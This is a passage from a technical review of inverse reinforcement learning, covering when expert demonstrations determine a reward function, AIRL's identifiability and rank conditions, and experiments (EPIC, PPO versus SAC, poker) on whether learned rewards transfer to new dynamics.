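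The paper proves that the first stage finds the true Q-function up to such an offset if the expert is soft-optimal, the score is exact and the slopes match perfectly. The old ambiguity returns through this offset, because changing b(s) adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is shaping with −b as the potential. The second stage chooses the offset that keeps the implied rewards small along the recorded transitions and makes Q zero in absorbing states. This preference is reasonable, but demonstrations alone cannot confirm it. LFIRL's rewards were consistently worse in the experiments without this preference.

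Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true ones on the same state-action pairs in six tasks: three mazes, a simulated kitchen, the Pen task and Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was 0.77 for LFIRL, 0.69 for ML-IRL and 0.66 for AIRL. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the rewards, was 0.85, 0.72 and 0.74 respectively. LFIRL had the highest value on five of the six tasks by each measure. In the mazes and the kitchen, policies trained on its reward also did best or nearly best in most settings.

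LFIRL took 0.43 hours on the smallest maze, including training the diffusion policy, and 1.87 hours on the kitchen. The fastest competing methods took 1.38 and 3.33 hours. These times do not appear to include training a new policy on the finished reward, which an engineer would still have to do. LFIRL learns the reward without practising in the environment, but it needs recorded trajectories from both the reference policy and the expert. Its results worsened with half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the score is reliable only near actions the expert took.

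## 2020 to 2026: Which rewards demonstrations can determine

LFIRL has to choose an offset for every state because the expert's choices do not determine it. More demonstrations from the same environment or a better algorithm would not determine it either. Since 2021, researchers have worked out exactly how much of the reward demonstrations leave undetermined, and which assumptions or extra data can determine the rest.

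### What a soft-optimal policy reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an observer who knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the expert's exact action probabilities. They prove that the observer can pick any function v that gives each state a number, and exactly one reward will make the expert's policy π soft-optimal with v as its value function. With an entropy weight of 1, that reward is

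r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

To see why, we can add γE[v(s′)] to both sides. The Q-function is then log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1, the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over the actions is v(s), as the soft value equations require.

For the courier, three choices of v give different rewards that all produce the same trips. Setting v to 2.41 at the depot, 2.13 at the junction and 0 at the customer recovers the true rewards. Setting v to 0 everywhere gives log π, the function that AIRL's f converges to. Setting v to 5 at the junction and 0 elsewhere gives a reward of −5.28 for driving to the junction and 4.87 for then taking the highway.

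Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 unknown rewards, but the policy provides only 80 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 20 missing numbers are the values of the states.

Any two rewards that fit the policy therefore differ by a shaping term averaged over the next state. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) credit Skalse and colleagues (2023) with the same result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper on fast rates extends it to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also change freely on any set of states and actions that the expert has zero probability of reaching.

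An expert who always takes the best action reveals less about the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that two quite different rewards can lead such an expert to the same policy, even setting aside constant rewards and rescaling.

### Experts with a deadline

The theorem assumes that the expert behaves the same way however much time remains. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies experts who act for a fixed number of steps under a reward that stays the same throughout. Changes in their behaviour as the deadline approaches can then reveal the missing values.

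Suppose an agent can stay in its room or switch to the other one. It receives a reward of 1 for each step spent in room B and 0 for each step spent in room A. On the last step, the expert chooses at random because no further reward depends on the move. This shows that staying and switching have the same reward within each room. With two steps left, an expert in room A switches 73% of the time. The log-odds of switching are therefore 1, which means the reward in room B is 1 higher than in room A.

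Kim and colleagues assumed deterministic dynamics, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, d + 1 steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Knowing the deadline doesn't help if the agent must cycle between groups of states, so the ambiguity between the two colours remains on the checkerboard from the AIRL section.

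AIRL cannot use this source of information in its usual form, because its policy π(a|s) does not depend on the time remaining.

### When a state-only reward is determined

AIRL instead restricts the reward to depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering these rewards from demonstrations, which generalises AIRL's first theorem. Such a condition follows from the shaping result.

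Suppose that two state-only rewards, r and r′, have the same soft-optimal policy. They then differ by shaping with some potential Φ:

r′(s) − r(s) = γ E[Φ(s′)|s,a] − Φ(s), for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. This means that in each state, the expected potential after a move must be the same for every action. If only constant functions Φ have this property, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant. If a non-constant Φ has it, adding the corresponding shaping to r produces a second state-only reward that fits the expert equally well and differs from r by more than a constant (for γ < 1).

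When the dynamics are deterministic, the expected potential is the potential of the next state, and the condition reduces to AIRL's decomposability. Decomposability is therefore necessary as well as sufficient in this case.

When transitions are random, decomposability is no longer equivalent to the exact condition. Decomposability depends only on whether a move from s can reach two states with positive probability, whereas the exact condition depends on how the probabilities differ between actions. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with one row per current state and one column per next state. The exact condition uses the matrix formed by subtracting one reference action's matrix from each of the others and stacking the differences. With |S| states, this stacked matrix must have rank |S| − 1, which is the highest possible because constants always satisfy the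 equations.

### A proposed rank condition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different test. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's actions to get a single matrix P, and claim that AIRL recovers the true state-only reward up to a constant if

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix. A follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes this condition as both necessary and sufficient.

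Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example to show that decomposability is not enough. From the middle state, the agent moves left, stays or moves right with probability 1/3 each. An agent in an outer state stays there. The middle state can lead to all three states, so the environment is decomposable. But P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward.

Whether that conclusion is right depends on what each action does, which P does not record. If the middle state has three actions, one for each destination, and the expert chooses evenly among them, all three states must have equal potentials, so the reward is determined even though the rank condition fails. If every action in the middle state leads to a random destination, the expert's choices there provide no information about where it wants to go. Both environments have the same P, so no test based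 on P alone can distinguish them.

An even smaller example, which appears in neither paper, shows that the rank condition is not sufficient. The environment has two states, and every action, from either state, leads to each of them with probability 1/2. It is decomposable because each state can lead to both. The rows of P − I are (−½, ½) and (½, −½), so its rank is 1, which equals |S| − 1. Both conditions hold, but the actions have no effect, so under any state-only reward the soft-optimal expert chooses uniformly at random. Rewards of 0 and 100 for the two states therefore fit its behaviour as well as rewards of 100 and 0. If the first pair is correct, an agent using the second would go to the wrong state in a new environment where it can choose its next state.

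The proof goes wrong after a correct start. Write b(s) for the error in the learned reward, r′(s) − r(s). Averaging the shaping equation over the expert's actions gives

(γP − I)Φ = b.

Zhang and colleagues then set b to zero, which makes the equation homogeneous. If the rank condition holds, its only solutions as γ approaches 1 are constants, and from this they conclude that Φ is constant. But b is the unknown error, so setting it to zero assumes what they want to prove. When b is not zero, the rank condition implies only that Φ is unique up to a constant for that b. In the two-state example with γ = 1, the potential (0, 10) solves the equation for b = (5, −5), so the learned reward can be 5 too high in one state and 5 too low in the other.

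Averaging also discards the requirement that every action give the same expected potential, and only that requirement could rule out such a Φ. The stated condition can also hold only in the limit, because γP − I is invertible, and so has rank |S|, for every γ below 1.

### The random-matrix argument

Engineers rarely know the transition probabilities P for a real environment, so Zhang, Zhou and Zhou treat P as random in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each state, they draw an independent exponential random number for every possible next state, then divide each number by the total to get probabilities. These probabilities follow a flat Dirichlet distribution, which favours no set of probabilities over another.

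The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou prove that, as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value of exactly 0, and with high probability all the others lie within about |S|^(−1/4) of 1. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. The result also holds when they set some probabilities to zero to represent obstacles, as long as the obstacles affect few states. They conclude that large environments almost always satisfy the rank condition, and that poor transfer must come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm inside AIRL. They test this second claim in experiments with other algorithms.

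The theorem about singular values may well be correct, but it does not support the conclusion about rewards. In this model the agent is roughly equally likely to land in any state, wherever it starts, so P is close to a matrix whose entries are all 1/|S|. If P were exactly that matrix, the singular values of P − I would be 0 and 1. That matrix extends the two-state counterexample to |S| states.

The result for the random model is more favourable in principle under the exact condition. If each action's transition matrix is drawn independently, the difference between two of them has rank |S| − 1 with probability 1, so a state-only reward is determined. This is consistent with the AIRL paper's experiment with 16 states and random transition probabilities, in which AIRL recovered the true reward.

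In large environments of this kind, however, the expert's behaviour contains very little information about the reward. With 900 states and rewards with a standard deviation of 1 across states, the log-odds between two actions are typically only about 0.05. The expert therefore takes the better action about 51% of the time, and detecting the preference would take thousands of observations in each state. Robots and mazes differ from this model because one step leads only to a few nearby states.

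### Demonstrations under several dynamics

An observer who sees the same expert in two environments can determine a reward that depends on the action as well. At the fork from the AIRL section, where left leads to the goal and right to the dead end, the expert goes left 73.1% of the time. The log-odds of 1 are the sum of two differences:

[r(left) − r(right)] + [r(goal) − r(dead end)] = 1.

An expert with the same reward in the environment with swapped actions goes left 26.9% of the time, which gives

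[r(left) − r(right)] − [r(goal) − r(dead end)] = −1.

Adding the equations shows that left and right have the same reward, and subtracting them shows that the goal's reward is 1 higher than the dead end's. The second set of demonstrations rules out the reward that AIRL's state-action version learned. Only the overall level of reward at the fork remains undetermined, because neither environment leads back to the fork.

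Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Each environment allows its own set of shaping terms, and a reward has to fit both. If the two sets have only constants in common, the reward is determined up to a constant. Experts with different discount factors can serve the same purpose as experts in different environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the requirement for two dynamics P¹ and P² as a rank condition:

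rank [E − γP¹, E − γP²] = 2|S| − 1.

Here each matrix has one row for every state-action pair, and E copies a state's value to each of its actions. The matrix inside the brackets has 2|S| columns, but its rank is at most 2|S| − 1 because of constants. Unlike the condition on rank(P − I), this one keeps the actions separate.

According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, their 2023 paper shows that a learned reward transfers exactly to all dynamics, or even just to all small variations around one, only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant. The reward may still depend on the action. AIRL's second theorem, that a reward must be state-only to transfer to all dynamics, can therefore hold only when the true reward is state-only.

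Using different discount factors requires knowing their values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) includes a toy problem in which two experts share a reward but discount the future differently. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward explained both experts and was unique up to a constant, so uniqueness alone is no evidence that a learned reward is correct. Only the right pair guarantees the right reward, and about 40% of the candidate rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

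### When the demonstrations are finite

These results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the results can fail badly with a finite sample. In their example, an expert receives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Under the first dynamics, the actions have no effect. Under the second, their only effect is that one action in the bad state makes staying there more likely by a small amount β.

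Rolland and colleagues' rank condition holds for any β above zero. But with β = 0.01, the true expert takes that action about 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the opposite preferences takes it about 50.2% of the time. Telling them apart takes tens of thousands of observations, so a learner could easily infer the reversed reward.

In a third environment, the good state is permanent, and an agent in the bad state can either stay or leave. A policy trained on the reversed reward stays in the bad state at about 96% of steps. Averaged over the two starting states, it loses 4.81 out of an optimal value of about 16.2, entropy included. (The paper's formula for the third environment contains a misprint, but these dynamics reproduce its stated loss.)

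Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The shaping terms for each dynamics form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards. Two such subspaces always share the line of constants, so the first of the "principal angles" between them is zero. The second principal angle, θ, measures how close the subspaces come to sharing another direction. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, a new policy trained on that reward loses at most

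ε / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

under any dynamics, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the guarantee four times weaker.

The constants make the guarantee extremely loose. With Shannon entropy, the usual choice, the bound grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). For four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an entropy weight of 1, it exceeds 8 × 10¹⁵ times ε. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large but describe the worst case. Using Tsallis entropy as the regulariser instead avoids the exponential growth.

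Their second theorem covers demonstrations from a single environment, as in most AIRL experiments. The learned reward still transfers approximately to an environment with different dynamics if the *largest* principal angle between the two environments is small. So a reward learned from one expert is safe to use only in environments similar to that expert's, whereas demonstrations from two experts should come from environments that differ as much as possible.

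They tested the first theorem in a grid world where wind pushes the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger wind increased the second principal angle, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with relabelled actions. It also worked better with more demonstrations, up to the largest number tested, one million per expert.

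### Fixing the reward by convention

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a source environment with expert demonstrations and a target environment with only recorded transitions, which need not come from an expert. The expert's policy leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward, and they supply it by assumption. The engineer chooses an "anchor" policy and states its average reward in every state, for instance that giving a patient no treatment always has a reward of zero.

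If the convention is wrong, the learned reward will be wrong too. Suppose an engineer sets the reward to zero for going right at the fork and for the only action available at the goal and at the dead end. The expert's choices then imply a reward of 1 for going left. After the swap, a policy trained on this reward goes left to the dead end 73.1% of the time.

Hao and colleagues take the convention as given and ask how errors in the learned reward affect the new policy. If the reward is estimated first and then used in the target environment, any error from the first stage enters the second directly. Their coupled minimax method instead solves the equations for both environments together. Small errors in solving the source equations then cancel to first order, although errors from having too few source transitions remain. For finite classes of candidate functions, they prove that the squared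 error in the target Q-function shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of source and target transitions. The resulting bound on the policy's loss is proportional to the square root of that sum.

A test in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions used 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. The coupled method cut the squared error in the Q-function from 5.41 to 3.17 and the error in the value function from 83.4 to 6.7. The policy hardly improved, as its loss relative to the optimum fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

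### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

When an engineer can easily change the environment but has limited access to experts, it helps to choose the environments well. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change an object's weight in minutes but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which of a fixed set of dynamics the expert faces next.

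Their algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics until it has a rough estimate of the reward. For each dynamics, it then computes how much the soft-optimal policy would change if each part of the reward changed slightly. Parts with a large effect are easy to learn from demonstrations under those dynamics, and errors in them are the most harmful when a policy is trained under the same dynamics. In each later round, the algorithm chooses the dynamics that would add the most information relative to what it already has.

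Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss over the available dynamics shrinks as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of demonstrated trajectories. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the dynamics can reveal, not on how many dynamics are available. For dynamics outside the set, the bound has a second term that no number of demonstrations can reduce. It covers the parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but that no available environment reveals.

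The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert is. The required length of the first phase depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues gave the first phase a third of the budget in their experiments.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner collected 100 trajectories from a set of ten dynamics, and they then measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. The dynamics in one set all differed from one another to a similar degree, while the other set included some that were nearly redundant and others that were unusual. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

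| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

On the evenly varied set, most of the gain came from using several environments, and cycling through them did nearly as well as choosing them actively. Active choice mattered more when some environments were redundant. The version without a first phase did best on both sets, although the guarantee does not cover it.

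In Villin and colleagues' experiments, a reward learned from one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy that received no further training. This agrees with the theory, since such a reward can contain arbitrary shaping, and their learners could assign a separate reward to every state-action pair. They did not test AIRL or a state-only reward.

They also used 100 random mazes in which the reward depends on reaching one of three goals. Without the first phase, active choice needed 20 trajectories to match what cycling achieved with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze moves at random, so the learner can infer that all reachable squares have the same reward.

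## 2020 to 2026: Experiments on whether recovered rewards transfer

The identifiability theorems assume that training reaches its optimum. In practice, AIRL may stop well short of it, so researchers have to test the learned reward itself, and the usual tests can make a bad reward look good or a good one look bad.

### Three ways to test a reward

The most common test of a learned reward is to train a new policy on it in the source environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can reject a good reward if the reinforcement-learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and can also pass a bad one. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent still goes to A, so the reward passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's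 last choice.

Retraining in a changed environment, as Fu and colleagues did with the maze and the ant, catches only those of these errors that the change exposes. Closing the road to B, for example, would reveal nothing. The result also depends on how well the new policy trains.

The third test compares the learned reward with the true one directly. Simple subtraction does not work, because shaping and rescaling change a reward's values without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues therefore designed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which ignores both. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

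C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S,A,S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions and not from the dynamics. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward, the first term in the brackets falls by the same amount, and the −Φ(s) cancels in the same way against the second. All shaped versions of a reward therefore have the same standard form. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

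EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 between equivalent rewards and 1 between a reward and its negative. For a state-only reward, the standard form is γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. If places A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and learned rewards of 2, 0 and 1, and the coverage distribution includes each place equally often, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. The distance reflects the error even though both rewards send the agent to A.

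EPIC requires the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. A large EPIC distance can also be harmless. For instance, if actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return regardless of the reward it was trained on.

For a small distance there is a guarantee. With finitely many states and actions, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most

16K‖r‖ × EPIC / (1 − γ),

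where ‖r‖ is the size of the true reward and K limits how much more often an optimal policy makes any transition than the coverage distribution does. The bound applies to unseen dynamics too, but it is very loose. With 16 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.99, K can be as high as 1,024, and the factor in front of ‖r‖ × EPIC is then about 1.6 million.

### A reward that failed in its own maze

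Gleave and colleagues applied all three tests to AIRL in the point maze from the original AIRL paper. They trained AIRL on 100,000 steps of expert data using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which, like TRPO, learns from samples of the current policy. Because AIRL's results varied so much, they ran it five times and kept the run with the highest true return. They then trained new policies on each learned reward with nine random seeds.

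For comparison, they fitted one reward to true reward values and another to preferences between pairs of short trajectories. They also designed a misleading reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a decoy location, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | AIRL's own policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
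|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL's own policies performed about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on its rewards failed in the same maze, so moving the wall was not the cause. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions made by AIRL's final policy, but not on those made by a policy starting from scratch. The optimiser is unlikely to be the cause, since PPO did well on three other rewards and the EPIC distances, which involve no retraining, were also large.

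The two fitted rewards used labels computed from the true reward, so the table is not a fair comparison of learning methods. Gleave and colleagues say they were evaluating distances, not algorithms. Each AIRL row also describes only one learned reward, regardless of how many policies they trained on it.

EPIC missed the flaw in the Mirage reward under random coverage. Mirage had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than either fitted reward did, because random movement rarely reached the decoy. Coverage that mixed random and expert actions revealed the flaw.

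In Fu and colleagues' version of this maze, AIRL's state-only reward had worked almost as well as the true one. Fu and colleagues used a linear reward, while Gleave and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which could more easily learn values that hold only near the expert's path. Neither group varied the network to test whether this mattered.

### AIRL with stored experience

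PPO and TRPO discard their samples after a few updates. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC reuse old samples from a replay buffer, so they need fewer interactions with the environment. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) combined SAC with AIRL's discriminator and the absorbing states from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Arnob first compared four versions of the reward on the ant, using one seed. The policy did best when trained on the state-only reward g alone, without the shaping or −log π term.

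Arnob then ran the maze and ant transfer tests with ten seeds. In the maze with the moved wall, the agent completed the task, but results varied widely between runs. A mixture of eight smaller policies reduced the variation, as did starting episodes from states an expert would visit. On the ant with disabled legs, the reward did not produce a walking policy, with or without the mixture.

Arnob suggests that the particular leg lengths may have favoured the original AIRL, but the reward or the starting point is a more likely explanation, because SAC trained on the true reward learned to move the same disabled ant, averaging 1,089. Arnob appears to have continued training the source policy, which explored little, whereas Fu and colleagues trained a new one.

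In *OPIRL*, Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) rewrote the matching objective so that it needs only the replay buffer and starting states. They kept AIRL's discriminator but used a reward that depends on the action, and added a cloning loss that applies when the critic's value for the expert's action is at least as high as for the policy's. They compared OPIRL with AIRL, f-IRL, cloning and two other imitation methods over five seeds. The imitation tests used one expert trajectory for each of five walking tasks and sixteen for each of two robot-arm tasks. In separate transfer tests in the MuJoCo simulator, they report that the other IRL methods could not match OPIRL and that the imitation methods failed to generalise. AIRL's theory gives no reason to expect an action-dependent reward to transfer, so the support for OPIRL's transfer is experimental.

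Two further methods were designed to improve on existing IRL. Receding-horizon IRL, published by Xu, Gao and Hsu in 2022, learns a state-dependent cost and is meant to handle noise and black-box dynamics. Zhang and colleagues list this study, along with Arnob's work and OPIRL, among those in which AIRL transferred poorly even with SAC. BC-IRL, published by Szot and colleagues in 2023, adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations. Maximum entropy methods, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, instead raise the reward around the demonstrations. BC-IRL's objective directly addresses the failure in Gleave and colleagues' maze, because a reward that cannot train a policy scores badly during learning.

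### PPO for the reward, SAC for the new policy

Zhang and colleagues replied in 2024 that these studies had used the wrong algorithm at the wrong stage. They recommend learning the reward with PPO inside AIRL and then training the new policy with SAC. To test this, they crossed the two choices, so that each algorithm served in the source environment and each in the target. Every combination faced five transfers, with five seeds each:

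| Group | Source environment | Target environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze, opening on the right | Maze, opening on the left |
| 2 | Maze, opening on the right | More complicated maze ("Multi") |
| 3 | Maze with a different layout ("Double") | "Multi" |
| 4 | Ant | Ant with disabled legs |
| 5 | Ant | Ant with legs twice as long |

Zhang and colleagues report results as learning curves, without numerical scores. PPO followed by SAC did best in all five groups and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. PPO followed by PPO also beat the other methods in group 1. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. OPIRL and a cloned policy without further training also did poorly. Groups 2 and 3 ended at similar levels, although their rewards came from different mazes.

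The experiment's strength is its crossed design. SAC could learn each target task from the true reward, so its failure on rewards learned with SAC points to a problem with those rewards. AIRL also imitated the expert well with SAC, learning faster than it did with PPO on four standard walking and swimming tasks.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a bad reward cannot produce a good policy, so researchers need only ensure that the policy is good. The maze results from Gleave and colleagues contradict this, because AIRL learned a good policy there, scoring −5.43, but its reward was useless. Gleave and colleagues also used PPO, so PPO alone does not guarantee success. Training time may explain part of the disagreement, since a policy may match the expert long before its reward is fit for reuse. Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL for one million steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues consider the reward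 learned only after four million steps in the maze and nine million on the ant. Six rewards saved during the million steps after those points all transferred well.

It is also unclear which reward they transferred. Their pseudocode retrains on AIRL's full log-odds, f − log π, rather than on g. If π is the new policy, this reward is g plus an entropy bonus and a shaping term that does not change the optimal policy. If π is the old policy, the reward would be close to zero wherever the imitation had succeeded.

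### Does SAC's entropy term spoil the reward?

The first of the two papers blames the entropy bonus in SAC. Its theorem states that if AIRL with SAC reproduces the expert's policy π, the learned state-only reward is

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γαE[log π(a′|s′)],

where Φ is some function of the state and α is SAC's entropy weight. The last term depends on the expert's policy and therefore on the source dynamics. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAC cannot separate the reward from the dynamics, whereas PPO, which they treat as having no entropy term, can.

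The term arises because the proof models the expert with the ordinary Q-function, which leaves out entropy, and the learner with the soft one. Unless several actions tie for best, an ordinary expert always takes the best one, so π is 1 for every action it takes, log π is 0, and the extra term disappears. (A soft-optimal learner could not match such an expert anyway, since it gives every action some probability.) If the expert is soft-optimal too, both equations contain the same entropy term, and subtracting one from the other cancels it.

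Then only the shaping remains, as in the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive for PPO. They take the original theorem to be about ordinary Q-functions, but Fu and colleagues define optimality as soft optimality throughout. So the first explanation mixes a hard-optimal expert with a soft-optimal learner, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer PPO.

Entropy can still cause a smaller problem that the theorem does not describe. AIRL's policy reward, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus, and SAC adds a second one, so the learner stays slightly more random than the expert, as in Luo and colleagues' analysis of GAIL. At the fork from the AIRL section, an extra entropy weight of 0.2 makes the learner settle at 71.3% left turns instead of 73.1%. With the best discriminator, g then rates the goal 1.09 above the dead end instead of the true 1, an error that is very unlikely to ruin a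 transfer.

### Or is the cause training variance?

The follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the same five transfers but drops the entropy explanation. It argues that AIRL's rank condition almost always holds, a claim disputed in the previous section, and so blames noise in off-policy training. To learn about a policy π from the actions of an older policy π_b, an algorithm can weight each sample by the ratio π(a|s)/π_b(a|s). If the old policy turned left half the time and the new one turns left 90% of the time, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. They average 1 but have a variance of 0.64, which makes each update noisier. For an on-policy algorithm, the ratio is always 1.

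The arithmetic is right but does not describe SAC, whose critic estimates the value of the stored action itself and uses the current policy only to choose the next action. SAC therefore needs no ratio, and the update that Arnob gives contains none. PPO does use a ratio, because it makes several passes over each batch while the policy changes. Gleave and colleagues made four passes per batch and clipped the ratio to limit its effect.

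The follow-up repeats the confusion about optimality in a new form. It defines the expert as soft-optimal, then treats it as always choosing the action with the highest Q-value. From this it infers that two rewards with the same optimal policy have Q-functions that differ only by a function of the state. This is true for soft-optimal policies but false for policies that always take the best action, since Q-values of (2, 1) and (2, 0) lead to the same choice but don't differ by a constant.

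An off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus should recover a good reward if entropy causes the poor rewards, but not if off-policy noise does. Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, an algorithm of that kind, but its imitation in the maze varied widely across ten seeds and its policy gradients vanished, so the comparison was inconclusive. TD3's deterministic policy also makes it a poor fit for a discriminator that contains π(a|s).

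A third possibility deserves a test. Arnob and Hoshino and colleagues trained the discriminator on the replay buffer, which contains old policies' behaviour, while its formula uses the current policy's probabilities. The best discriminator then has

f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log [ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_R(s,a)],

where ρ_R is the buffer's occupancy measure. Even when π matches the expert, f keeps a trace of earlier mistakes. Suppose the learner at the fork has reached 73.1% left turns, but only 60% of the trips in the buffer went left. The state-only reward g then rates the goal 2.19 above the dead end instead of 1. Fu and colleagues also used old samples, but only from the previous 20 iterations. If Zhang and colleagues' SAC runs fed the discriminator from the buffer, this could account for their results without either explanation. Running SAC with a discriminator trained only on fresh samples would show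 whether it does.

### Checks outside simulated robots

econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation for a software package that estimates rewards in models of economic choice, reports a test on a synthetic problem small enough to solve exactly, with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward depended only on the state and was linear in four known features. The estimator received the true transition probabilities and 24,000 observed steps. After 150 rounds, the learned policy was almost identical to the expert's, with a total variation distance of 0.006. The normalised error in the reward was larger, at about 10%.

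The page also reports losses of 0.0029 after a change in the reward, 0.0038 after a change in the transitions and 0.0050 after the removal of an action. These figures do not test whether the learned reward transfers, because the developers ran the old policy unchanged in the new problem instead of training a new one on that reward. The old policy, a copy of the old expert, lost almost nothing, so the changes cannot have required much new behaviour. The 10% error is therefore the more relevant figure for the reward, and it comes from nearly ideal conditions for AIRL.

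*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) applied AIRL to a much harder case, heads-up limit hold'em poker. This two-player game has hidden cards and a payoff only at the end of each hand. The study used a public dataset of more than a million decisions. The dataset doesn't include the private cards of players who folded, so AIRL learned only from calls, raises and checks.

The researchers then trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learning agent, on AIRL's reward and played it against another DQN trained on the real payoffs. Over a million tournaments, the AIRL agent lost 693 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 34. Folding every hand would lose about 750 thousandths, the average of the two forced bets, so the learned reward was nearly useless. The researchers' own variant won 96 thousandths per hand, above the margin of 50 that professionals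 consider meaningful.

That variant, H-AIRL, adds random noise to the policy's actions and a loss for departing from the expert's actions. It can also fit the reward to true payoffs where these are available, so it may use information that AIRL lacks. Silue and colleagues state that its reward is not guaranteed to transfer. The rules of the game stayed the same, so this is mainly a test in the source environment, although the agent faced different opponents from the recorded players. Poker also violates AIRL's assumptions, because the cards are random and the players cannot see the full state. The missing folds alone could have caused much of the poor performance.

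### A few mazes and one ant

Nearly all the evidence on whether AIRL's rewards transfer to changed dynamics comes from experiments on the 2017 paper's point maze and four-legged ant, and a few variants of each. Diwan and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah are an exception.

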